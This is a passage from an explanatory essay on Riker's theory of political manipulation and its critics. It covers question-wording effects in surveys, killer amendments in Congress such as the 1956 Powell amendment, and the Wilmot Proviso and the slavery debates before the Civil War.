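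Mackie argues in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, a late chapter of his book, that the same reasoning also defeats Riker's liberalism. If removal from office were random, rulers could not reduce the risk by governing well. Dowding replies that "arbitrary" does not mean random here, and that liberalism needs only a positive correlation between governing well and staying in office. He does not accept that such a correlation supports populism. But it does make an election fallible evidence of how voters judge their government, which is close to what Coleman and Ferejohn claim. Riker can therefore keep his liberalism only if he gives up the stronger claim that we can learn nothing from election results.

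### Losers who can reopen the question

Against Riker, Nicholas Miller (1983) argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that cycles help to keep a democracy together, because people who lost today have a realistic hope of winning later and so a reason to stay in the system. Suppose three regions divide $90 million by majority vote. North and East award themselves $45 million each. West can then offer East $55 million and keep $35 million, after which North can offer West an even split. Some majority can overturn any division, so no region has to expect permanent exclusion. By contrast, if 60% of a country's voters agree on everything and the other 40% oppose them on everything, every question has a Condorcet winner and the minority never wins.

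Anthony McGann (2006), in *The Logic of Democracy*, used a similar argument against special protections for minorities. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change a law lets a minority that likes the present law block any change, but makes change harder for a minority that suffers under it. Under simple majority rule, either group can look for allies.

Miller and McGann accept most of Riker's description, including his point that a result need not express a unique popular will, but they reject his verdict on majority rule. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with Mackie's. If cycles are as rare as Mackie believes, they can't be what keeps losers loyal, although losers may still win by changing people's minds. And some decisions, such as going to war, are very hard to reverse, so a later majority is little comfort to those who lost.

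### New issues as reasons left out

Riker classed adding a dimension as manipulation, but the dimension may be one that should have counted all along. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had allowed for this possibility in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), which described politics as a contest over which conflict will dominate. A society contains many possible conflicts, each of which would divide people differently, and people can't fight them all at once. Whoever chooses the conflict therefore largely decides who wins. Schattschneider thought that people who are losing a private quarrel try to widen it by bringing in bystanders, much as the losers in Riker's later account raise new issues. But he also stressed that political organisations keep some conflicts out of politics altogether, which implies that the old agenda is no more neutral than the new one.

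Adding or removing an option can also change what the others mean. Mackie borrows an example from Arrow about a woman who ranks cold war above hot war and hot war above disarmament, because disarming would amount to surrender. If hot war becomes impossible, she prefers disarmament to cold war. Dowding replies that her preferences are consistent, since disarmament without the threat of attack is a different option. Someone who changes the options may therefore be giving people a new choice to judge on its merits, rather than tricking them into misjudging an old one.

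Schattschneider's account also shows why a new issue doesn't always improve a decision, since a new conflict can displace an existing one rather than join it. In his reading of the American presidential election of 1896, a division between North and South pushed aside an economic conflict that had been uniting poor farmers across regions, and left much of the country with only one serious party.

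In the example of 100 voters in three blocs, party D won while bloc N gave issue 2 no weight, and party W won once N gave it more weight than issue 1. If N's members, after thinking it over, would give issue 2 half the weight of issue 1, then the first campaign ignored a real concern but the right party won, while the second exaggerated that concern and the wrong party won. If they would give issue 2 twice the weight of issue 1, W's maneuver corrected a mistake. We cannot tell which of these happened from who raised the issue or why, so Riker can show that a new dimension changed a result without showing that it made the result worse.

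### The factual questions that remain

Riker and his critics disagree most clearly on three questions of fact: how often manipulation works, how long its effects last, and what happens when opponents fight back with their own issues, information and strategic votes. Measuring how often it works requires a count of all attempts and a way of estimating voters' rankings that doesn't assume the answer. On how long the effects last, Levmore thinks that a determined majority gets its way in a democracy, though it may have to vote repeatedly. If a majority loses to a clever amendment but passes its bill the following year, the amendment only delayed the bill, whereas a new issue that divides a party for a generation does lasting harm to that party's majority. Opponents' responses matter because a maneuver that works on an unprepared audience may fail against rivals who have had a week to respond.

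## The survey psychologists' view: answers depend on the question

Riker and Mackie disagree about how well votes reveal what people want, but both assume that people want something definite before anyone asks them. In Riker's account, preferences stay fixed while the choice changes. Many psychologists and political scientists who study surveys think instead that people often have no settled opinion and build an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, a pollster can change which side has the majority just by rewording the question.

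### Three classic experiments

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans, and to choose between a sure programme and a gamble. One group of 152 read that the sure programme would save 200 people, while the gamble had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the sure programme, while the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure programme.

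Both groups faced the same options, so the two wordings are equivalence frames. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose the size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives. The word "saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point. Saving 200 people for certain then counts as a gain of 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 counts as a gain of 8.2, so the sure programme looks better. The word "die" makes no deaths the reference point. Then 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

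Forty years earlier, Donald Rugg had asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, reports in her column *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second would forbid them. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's view that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties "more apparent".

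Later studies find the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" on some questions but not others. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey based at the University of Chicago, 19% of respondents would forbid marriages between blacks and whites, while 32% would not allow them. But 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it, which is no real difference.

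The best-replicated result comes from the same survey. Its interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems, and since 1984 they have used different wordings with random parts of the sample. In 1985, 19.3% said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 64.7% said so of "assistance to the poor". Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined 15 rounds of the survey, with about 29,300 respondents, and found a gap that averaged 43.7 points and was never smaller than 38. AP-NORC (2020) reported a similar split of 62% to 19%.

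Other changes of wording in the same experiments had much smaller effects, or none:

| Standard wording | Variant | "Too little", standard minus variant |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 points |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| The space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

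The word "assistance" does not always raise support. It did badly when the money went to big cities, and it made no significant difference in YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024), a survey of 1,110 American adults. Half of them answered questions about "government welfare" and half about "government assistance". These were not the General Social Survey's questions, so the older gap may come as much from the word "poor" as from the word "welfare".

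### How people build an answer

Zaller proposed a general explanation, the receive, accept and sample model, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). The model is about considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue.

- **Receive:** the more attention people pay to an issue, the more messages about it reach them.
- **Accept:** people resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. They store the rest as considerations, which may contradict each other.
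- **Sample:** when a question comes, people average the considerations that come to mind most easily, which are often the ones they have thought about recently.

Suppose a woman has ten considerations about spending on poverty. Six of them, such as a neighbour who can't afford heating, favour spending more, and the other four, such as a news story about fraud, favour spending less. She answers according to the first one that comes to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, she favours more spending 60% of the time. If an interviewer asks her twice, some months apart, the probability that she gives the same answer both times is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

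If the word "welfare" makes each of the four unfavourable considerations three times as likely to come to mind, her chance of favouring more spending falls to 6 in 18, or 33%. If "assistance to the poor" instead makes each of the six favourable ones three times as likely, her chance rises to 18 in 22, or 82%. The same set of considerations therefore produces both the unstable answers and the wording effect. Among a thousand people like her, about 60% would favour more spending in every poll with the neutral wording, although nearly half would change their answer from one poll to the next. Steady poll results are therefore weak evidence that individuals have settled opinions.

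People often give different answers to the same survey question at different times. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that when interviewers asked Americans the same questions in January and June 1980, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no meaningful opinion and answer almost at random to be polite. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have stable attitudes, but vague questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who fits neither account. In May the teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers were sincere. Zaller and Feldman had written in *Frame of Reference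 and the Survey Response* (1987) that people who understand a question differently each time are in effect answering different questions.

To test the model, they interviewed 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. When interviewers asked people to talk about an issue before answering, about three-quarters showed some sign of conflict. Others explained their answers afterwards. Among these, 87% to 96% of people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both interviews, depending on the issue. Only 50% to 59% of those whose remarks were evenly divided did so, although there were just 7 to 11 such people on each issue.

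People who discussed the issue before answering were no more consistent a month later than people who did not, and the less informed among them were less consistent than the less informed in the other group. This contradicts the prediction that people who stop to think draw on more considerations and so give more reliable answers. The comparison was not quite fair, because only the group that did not discuss the issue could easily say that they had no opinion, and many of its less informed members did.

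Twenty years after the book appeared, Zaller wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that he still thought the model sound. But he admitted he had understated the force of opinions politicians cannot easily shape, including some that citizens may be unable to express to a pollster.

### Emphasis frames and salience

Psychologists often write an attitude as a sum, known as the expectancy-value formula:

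attitude = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + …

Here v is how good or bad the option looks on one consideration, and w is the weight the person gives that consideration. For example, a voter deciding whether the city should permit an extremist rally might rate permission +4 on free speech and −6 on public safety. With weights of 0.5 each, her attitude is 2 − 3 = −1, and she opposes permission. If a newspaper presents the rally as a test of free speech and her weights become 0.7 and 0.3, her attitude is 2.8 − 1.8 = +1, and she supports permission.

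An emphasis frame therefore changes the same weights that express salience in the spatial model. If v is minus the option's distance from the voter on an issue, the sum is that model's cost formula with the sign reversed. Magnuson's appeal to the Senate's powers was an emphasis frame in this sense. An equivalence frame, like the one in the disease problem, changes v by moving the reference point. If the newspaper gives the voter a reason she had never thought of, it adds a new term to the sum, which is closer to persuasion.

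A change of weights leaves ideal points where they were, but in Zaller's model the measured ideal points can move too. The teacher's position on government services was an average of whatever came to mind, so the measured ideal point moved. How far this happens in politics is less certain, because most of these experiments show each person only one frame, and rival frames may weaken the effect.

### When wording gives people a reason

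Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints on a landscape. A rational person's preference shouldn't reverse with the wording, just as the taller of two mountains shouldn't become the shorter one when the viewer moves. But the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can convey information. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably guess from those words that it was.

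The disease problem may work similarly. A student might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure programme in the first version saves at least as many people as the gamble does on average. In the second version, at least as many people die under the sure programme as die on average under the gamble, so both majorities chose sensibly.

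*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) treats a survey as a kind of conversation, in which respondents work out what the researchers mean and why they want to know. If an interviewer asks how happy they are and then how satisfied they are, respondents tend to assume the second question is about something else. Some respondents also use their answers to show loyalty to a party, whatever they believe.

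Two wordings may also name different policies. A city can refuse to allow a rally on its own land without making rallies a crime, and Frankovic notes that "allow" may suggest approval as well as permission. The same could be true of "welfare" and "the poor". In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Smith found that people who wanted less spending on welfare tended to complain about their taxes, while people who wanted less spending on the poor did not. Racial attitudes were equally tied to both wordings, so they do not explain the gap. He concluded that "welfare" also makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. Someone can consistently believe that the country spends too little on the poor and too much on welfare.

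The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that a person can know that two descriptions fit the same act and still reasonably value it differently under each. In Greek myth, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to a goddess before his fleet can sail to Troy. He prefers obeying the goddess to failing his army, and failing his army to murdering his daughter, though he knows that obeying the goddess means murdering his daughter. His preferences resemble the cycle among Ines, Tom and Ruth, but within one person. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon has made no mistake, because each description captures something that matters.

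These replies explain wording effects better than instability. The teacher heard the same question twice, so the wording could not have justified a new answer. Question order is a harder case. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said so if interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question brought up fairness, which is a good reason to let the reporters in, but many people evidently did not think of it until they were prompted.

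### Is there a preference under the frames?

Some frames hide a preference that a clearer question would reveal. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the two choices, 73% of people took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. When 86 other people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better pair. People wanted more money in both cases, but showing the choices separately had hidden which pair offered it.

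The disease problem has no such solution. A student who sees both versions will realise that they describe the same outcomes, but neither wording is neutral, and the student still has to decide whether to gamble with lives.

The survey psychologists disagree with Riker most deeply over whether a voter always has a true preference. Riker's Zeus knows every voter's true tastes and lacks only the rule for adding them up. If Zeus looked into the mind of the woman with ten considerations, he would find reasons on both sides but no single answer. Zaller and Feldman accept that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance", but her central tendency is 33%, 60% or 82% depending on the question. Weighting all ten considerations equally would give 60%, but that is also a decision about what should count.

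Magnuson needed senators who already cared about the Senate's powers. A campaigner whose audience has no settled view can get a favourable answer more easily, but has less reason to expect it to last until the vote. This is a problem for Mackie's side, because a better poll can't uncover a preference that doesn't exist. Yet people whose considerations all favour the same side will give much the same answer to any fair question, so a democrat can discover what they want. On issues where most people have conflicting considerations, asking for their opinion also influences it.

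## Do killer amendments defeat bills that a majority wants?

Congress is a good place to check Riker's claim because it records many of its votes by name. A killer amendment is an amendment that a chamber adopts and that causes the defeat of a bill it would otherwise have passed. To prove that one occurred, a historian has to show that the amendment passed, that the amended bill failed, and that the original bill would have passed. Roll calls show the first two but almost never the third, because the House votes on amendments first, and once it adopts one, it no longer has the original bill to vote on. As with Mackie's "obscurity of preferences", somebody has to estimate how members would have voted.

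A killer amendment also requires an unusual set of preferences. Majorities must prefer the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended bill, which forms a cycle. Levmore notes that voting on amendments first and then on the bill will find the Condorcet winner if there is one. So if members vote sincerely, an original bill that could beat both alternatives will survive the amendment vote and pass. Finocchiaro and Jenkins add in their 2006 working paper, *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, that sincere voters can't produce such a cycle on a single issue dimension. The amendment has to bring in a second issue, as Riker's theory of heresthetic suggests.

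Insincere votes make a killer amendment possible even when members differ on only one dimension. Members who want a bill to go further support the amendment, and members who oppose the bill join them to make the bill too extreme for moderates. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal looked for this pattern in Congress and found little systematic evidence of it.

### The Powell amendment

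Riker's best-known example is a 1956 bill to help states pay for school buildings. Two years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court had ruled against segregated public schools, and much of the South was resisting. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions. According to the online roll-call archive Voteview (*84th Congress > House > Vote 122*), the House adopted his amendment on 5 July by 225 to 192. The same day it rejected the amended bill by 194 to 224.

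Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells an early version of Riker's explanation, which divides the House into three groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

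Suppose any two of the three groups outnumber the third. Northern Democrats and Republicans prefer the amended bill to the original, so the amendment passes. Southern Democrats and Republicans prefer no bill to the amended bill, so the bill fails. But northern and southern Democrats prefer the original bill to no bill, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The House always leaves the option of doing nothing until last, and in a cycle the last option wins, as the road did in the councillors' vote. If the House had left either version of the bill until last, that version would have passed.

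If these rankings are right, a majority preferred the original bill to no bill. But a majority also preferred the amended bill to the original, so passing the original would also have gone against what a majority wanted. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a thwarted majority than it first seems.

The tallies also show that the groups can't simply be the parties. If everyone had voted sincerely according to the table, the 194 votes for the amended bill would all have come from northern Democrats, the amendment's other 31 votes from Republicans, and the 192 votes against the amendment from southern Democrats. But the House had about 200 Republicans, so the three rankings at best describe types of member that cut across party lines.

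### Did the original bill have a majority?

If all 194 members who voted for the amended bill would also have accepted the original, the original would have needed only 16 of the other 224 members to pass, by 210 to 208. Each of those 194 who would have refused to fund segregated schools raises the number needed by one. The argument is therefore mostly about how many southern Democrats wanted federal money for schools without conditions.

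Riker's main critics are Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers (1990), John Gilmour (2001) and Mackie. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that all of them, using different methods, question his assumption that most southern Democrats supported the bill before Powell's amendment. Krehbiel and Rivers proposed a rival model of the voting. Mackie builds on it and adds evidence from what the House did the following year. Gilmour called his article an "obituary" for the cycle.

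Riker's own account also changed, and Mackie distinguishes two versions. In the first, Riker argued that either there was a natural cycle or opponents of school aid had voted strategically for the amendment. In the second, he dropped the possibility of a natural cycle and revised both his estimates of members' preferences and his account of the strategic voting.

If the Republicans in the table had preferred the original bill to the amended one, and supported Powell's amendment only to sink the bill, the original would have been the Condorcet winner. It would have beaten the amended bill with the votes of southern Democrats and Republicans, and beaten no bill with the votes of all the Democrats. Insincere votes would have defeated it, which would be a much better example of harmful manipulation than a natural cycle.

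In 1957 the House considered another school construction bill. On 1 August it rejected an anti-segregation amendment, according to a chronology in the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*. The bill died anyway when members struck out its enacting clause, the opening words that give a bill legal force. A school bill failed even without Powell's condition, which favours the critics. But this is only indirect evidence about the 1956 majority, because the bill was different and voters had since elected a new House.

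The other evidence is a whip count, which Evans, in *Whip Counts*, describes as an informal poll that party leaders take, usually within days or hours of a decision. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the leaders sort members into yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no, no, and not responding. In a 2003 conference paper, Lawrence Evans and three colleagues reported on a Democratic count for the 1956 bill. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins's summary, so many southern Democrats favoured the original bill or leaned towards it on a straight vote that it would have passed easily.

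The count is better evidence than an estimate based on party and region because the leaders asked the members themselves before the vote. But the surviving Republican counts cover only 1975 to 1980, so Republican votes on the original bill still have to be estimated. Also, a southern Democrat who expected Powell's amendment to pass could promise to support the original bill, knowing that he would probably never have to. The count still makes it more likely than not that Powell's amendment killed the bill, though the failure in 1957 leaves real doubt.

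Powell's amendment did not always stop a bill from passing the House. In May 1960 the House voted 218 to 181 to add a similar condition to another school construction bill (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*). It then passed the amended bill, but the bill never became law.

### Voting against an amendment you favour

Northern Democrats could have saved the 1956 bill by voting against an amendment they liked, just as Ines voted for the library to stop the road. If 17 of the amendment's supporters had switched, it would have failed 208 to 209. Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that a bill's supporters can always defeat a killer amendment this way if they know one another's preferences. In theory, then, killer amendments shouldn't succeed.

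Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) argue in *Farquharson and Fenno* that legislators want to win votes in the chamber but also to please their constituents, who judge them by the positions they take. On the Powell amendment, some members apparently voted strategically while others who could have done so did not. Denzau and colleagues attribute the difference to what each member believed about opinion in the House and in the district.

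Suppose a northern Democrat values school aid at 100 points and thinks there is a 2% chance that his vote will decide whether the amendment passes. Voting against it to protect the bill is then worth 2 points to him. If he would lose 5 points by explaining a vote against desegregation to voters at home, he will support the amendment even though he knows it may kill the bill. If he belonged to a group of exactly 17 who had agreed to switch together, his vote would be decisive and switching would be worth 100 points. But if 18 members were willing, each would prefer to be the one who did not have to switch.

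This explanation keeps everyone rational, but Mackie argues that the 1957 vote refutes it. He says the same legislators who had failed to vote strategically in 1956 voted strategically against the desegregation amendment a year later. If constituents would not tolerate such a vote in 1956, it is hard to see why they accepted it in 1957. Perhaps a member who has seen a bill die can explain the vote more easily. That would save Riker's account of 1956, but it would also mean that the manipulation worked only until its victims learned from it.

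### The Depew amendment

Riker tells a similar story about the direct election of senators, whom state legislatures chose until 1913. Direct election required a constitutional amendment, and Chauncey Depew, a Republican senator from New York, proposed a rider giving the federal government power over the elections. Many southern senators wanted direct election but feared that federal supervision would protect Black voters.

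A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber, so a killer amendment can succeed without a majority cycle. Suppose that 62 of 90 senators support direct election, two more than the 60 required. A majority adds the voting-rights rider, ten southern supporters withdraw their support, and a proposal that would have passed fails with 52 votes. There is no cycle, because a majority prefers the version with the rider both to the original and to no change, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

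Riker attributes the earlier defeats of direct election to the rider, but Congress's later approval also needs explaining. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie estimates senators' preferences separately for the Congresses of 1909–11 and 1911–13, and lists the senators who took over seats between the two. If the proposal succeeded because new senators favoured it, the rider need not have caused the earlier defeats. Either way, a majority that wanted direct election got it within a few years.

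### How often it happens

Riker picked his cases, but later researchers searched more systematically.

John Wilkerson (1999) examined 76 supposed killer amendments from 1993 to 1996. He could not attribute any bill's defeat to them, and found very little strategic voting. Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, added two cases from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, bringing the number of successful killers in the literature to five. The others included the Powell and Depew amendments and the Wilmot Proviso, an attempt in the 1840s to keep slavery out of territory won from Mexico. All five concerned race. Jenkins and Munger think that race was so important to constituents, and so easy to understand, that members did not dare vote strategically.

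Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched every recorded vote in the House from 1953 to 2004, and narrowed the list in stages:

| Stage | Measures left |
|---|---|
| Failed on a recorded final vote | 134 |
| House had adopted an amendment by recorded vote | 26 |
| Votes fit the pattern of a second issue | 20 |
| Coalitions also changed between the two votes | 8 |
| Debates and press accounts also fit | At most 5 |

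To look for a second issue, Finocchiaro and Jenkins used NOMINATE scores, which place each member on two dimensions based on their votes. If an amendment only makes a bill more liberal or more conservative, the same dimension should explain the votes on both. For each vote, they also drew the line that best separated the yes votes from the no votes. Nearly parallel lines mean that the same coalition formed twice, which is evidence that the amendment was not a killer. The lines were parallel for a forestry bill in the late 1990s but differed by about 30 degrees for Powell's amendment and the school bill. Of the eight cases left after these tests, they rated Powell's amendment a likely killer and the other seven only possible ones.

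One of the new cases is a 1983 bill to fund the Treasury and the postal service. The House added an amendment that barred the use of health-benefit funds for abortions unless the mother's life was in danger. Republicans opposed the bill with or without it, and the amendment drove away liberal Democrats who would otherwise have voted yes. The two lines were about 90 degrees apart. One member said afterwards that the bill would have passed with the votes of the pro-choice members, which is some evidence about the original bill, though from only one person. (A rider can also help its own cause, as when supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws tried to attach it to larger legislation.)

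Another is a 1974 sugar bill, which failed 175 to 209 after the House added wage protections for field workers. The chair of the Agriculture Committee had warned members not to turn a sugar programme into social legislation. Contemporary accounts suggest that some Republicans withdrew their support because of the labour amendments.

These amendments may have killed their bills unintentionally. Finocchiaro and Jenkins think the sponsor of the abortion amendment may have cared more about the policy than about defeating the bill. An amendment that defeats a bill without intent is still a killer amendment, but it is a weaker example of heresthetic.

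There were at most five cases in 52 years, or about one per decade and 4% of the 134 defeats. That is far too few to support Riker's view that manipulation is typical of democratic politics, at least on the House floor. The true number could be lower, because for most of these cases nobody has shown that the original bill had a majority.

### The votes nobody sees

The searches miss any killer amendment that worked before the vote. Party leaders who expect an amendment to split their majority may never bring the bill to the floor, or may offer the amendment's sponsor something to drop it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge this problem, and all the likely killers they found date from before the mid-1980s, when the majority party began to control amendments more tightly. *The Cost of Majority‐Party Bias* notes that the special rules under which the House debates major bills often strictly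 limit amendments.

Killer amendments may therefore be scarce in recent years because few amendments split a majority, or because leaders have learned to keep them off the floor. Leaders have good reason to try, because the minority party gets most of its leverage over legislation at the amendment stage, according to *The best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch*, a later study of the House. But a leader who blocks a killer amendment may be protecting a majority that wants the original bill, so the scarcity does not imply that many majorities are thwarted. The greater concern is that leaders may abandon bills that a majority wants.

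Some amendments are also missing because nobody recorded who voted for them. Until the early 1970s, House rules did not allow recorded votes in the Committee of the Whole, where the House debates most amendments. The most famous suspected poison pill passed on one of these unrecorded votes. In February 1964 Howard Smith, a Virginia Democrat who opposed the civil rights bill, proposed adding "sex" to its ban on discrimination in employment. Emanuel Celler, the bill's floor manager, spoke against the addition, but the House adopted it by 168 to 133. Two days later the House passed the bill by 290 to 130, and it became law that summer.

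Smith's motives are still in dispute. Many people thought he wanted to make the bill harder to pass, but he had also supported an equal rights amendment for women. Whatever he intended, the amendment was not a killer, because the bill passed. Many members wanted a civil rights law, and few of them would abandon it over the addition, even if they thought the addition was a mistake. Members' suspicions are therefore poor evidence of what an amendment will do, which fits Wilkerson's finding that alleged killer amendments rarely defeat bills.

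### What evidence would settle it

The most direct evidence of whether an amendment killed a bill is a vote on the original bill soon after the amended one fails. Finocchiaro and Jenkins know of only one such case among the accepted killer amendments. A Reconstruction-era bill to fund the College of William and Mary in Virginia came back for a vote in its original form two months after a race-based amendment had killed it.

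Where there was no second vote, a private count is the best substitute if it covers both parties and compares all the options. For the school bill, this would mean finding out how many Republicans would have supported the original and how many northern members who wanted desegregation would have accepted school aid without it. Letters and office records could help fill these gaps.

Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, propose a statistical test of whether members voted strategically. A member who foresees that the amended bill will fail knows that a vote for the amendment is in effect a vote for no bill. Votes on Powell's amendment should therefore look like a choice between the original bill and no bill if members voted strategically, and between the original and amended bills if they voted sincerely. A researcher can fit both accounts to the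 roll calls and compare them. The test depends on assumptions about what members expected, and the House voted on this sequence only once. It also can't replace the missing vote on the original bill, because a finding that members voted sincerely on the amendment would not show whether that bill had a majority.

For bills that never reached the floor, researchers would need to find those that leaders dropped after a whip count. Evans's archive contains more than 600 whip counts. A count showing a majority for a bill, together with a letter saying that leaders withdrew it for fear of an amendment, would be evidence of a killer amendment that does not appear in roll-call records.

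## Did slavery and race split governing coalitions by design?

Riker's broadest claim is that politicians who kept losing national elections used slavery to break up the party that kept beating them. The Democrats, first under Andrew Jackson, won six of the eight presidential elections from 1828 to 1856 with a coalition of farmers from North and South. The Whigs, their main rivals for most of that time, drew on commercial interests and also had support in both regions.

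Mackie (2009) sets out Riker's argument in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, a chapter on Lincoln's election. Democratic leaders kept slavery out of national politics through the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which banned slavery north of a line across the western territories. Economic questions then divided the parties. Northern Whigs searched for an issue that would split the Democrats, tried slavery in 1846 and succeeded with it in 1860.

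Riker is right that keeping slavery off the agenda took effort. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives set antislavery petitions aside without discussing them. But Jackson's party did not exist in 1820, and DeWitt and Schwartz point out in *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America* that the compromises of 1820 and 1850 were between regions rather than parties. Anyone who raised slavery in 1846 was reviving an old conflict that divided both parties.

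### The Wilmot Proviso

On 8 August 1846, three months into the war with Mexico, President James Polk asked Congress for $2 million to help negotiate a peace that would give the United States Mexican land. David Wilmot, a first-term Democrat from Pennsylvania, moved to ban slavery in any territory acquired from Mexico. The House added his proviso 83 to 64, voted 94 to 78 against setting the bill aside, and passed the amended bill 85 to 80. According to McPherson's *Ordeal by Fire* (2001), every northern Whig and all but four northern Democrats voted for the proviso, while every southern Democrat and all but two southern Whigs voted against it.

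Riker claimed that members' preferences among no money, money without conditions and money with the proviso formed a cycle. Mackie (2003) replies that Riker misread the congressional record of the vote. The tallies support Mackie, since the House voted for the amended bill over the original by 83 to 64 and over no bill by 85 to 80. If members voted sincerely, the amended bill was the Condorcet winner.

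Riker also claimed that the option members liked least, no money and no proviso, prevailed. It did that summer, but Mackie blames "mischiefs and blunders" rather than deep instability. Southern Democrats in the Senate planned to strip out the proviso and send the bill back to the House. John Davis, a Massachusetts Whig, tried to hold the floor until there was no time for that, which would force the Senate to accept the amended bill or get nothing. But the two chambers' clocks were eight minutes apart, and the House adjourned before the Senate could vote.

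In February 1847 the House passed a $3 million version of the bill with the proviso by 115 to 106, and the Senate passed one without it. McPherson writes that 23 northern Democrats gave way under pressure from the administration and Polk got his money. Jenkins and Munger count the proviso as a successful killer amendment, but the House passed the amended bill both times, and the proviso's supporters delayed the money by only about seven months.

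Davis's maneuver shows that at least one northern Whig used the proviso tactically, but the men who prepared it were northern Democrats, many of them allies of the former president Martin Van Buren. They resented that southern delegates had revived a rule requiring a two-thirds majority to deny Van Buren the 1844 nomination, and that Polk had since cut tariffs and vetoed a popular bill for rivers and harbours. They chose Wilmot to move the amendment because he was friendly with southerners and could easily get the floor. The proviso was therefore planned, but by a losing faction inside the governing party.

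The Whigs had reason to fear the issue, which divided them by section almost as completely as it divided the Democrats. They won the presidency in 1848, when Van Buren ran for the new Free Soil Party, which opposed slavery in the territories. But their candidate, Zachary Taylor, was a slaveholder who took no public position on the proviso. The Whig party collapsed within ten years.

### Lincoln's question at Freeport

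Many Democrats answered the proviso with "popular sovereignty", the idea that the settlers of each territory should decide about slavery. The formula didn't specify when they could decide, so the party's Northern and Southern wings could each campaign on their own reading. Northern Democrats said the first territorial legislature could ban slavery. Southern Democrats said settlers could ban it only when they wrote a state constitution, and that slavery would be legal until then.

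Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, wrote popular sovereignty into the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854, which repealed the Missouri Compromise line. In Riker's theory, losers raise new issues, but Douglas, who did as much as anyone to reopen the conflict over slavery, was a leader of the majority party. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott* that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories.

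Abraham Lincoln ran for Douglas's Senate seat in 1858 as the candidate of the Republican Party, formed four years earlier to oppose the spread of slavery. In their debate at Freeport on 27 August, Lincoln asked whether settlers could lawfully exclude slavery before they formed a state constitution, which popular sovereignty had left vague. Answering no would offend voters in Illinois, while answering yes would offend the southern Democrats whose support Douglas needed to become president in 1860. Douglas said yes, arguing that slavery could not last "a day or an hour" without local police regulations, which a hostile legislature could refuse to pass. He kept his seat, but two years later the southern Democrats rejected him.

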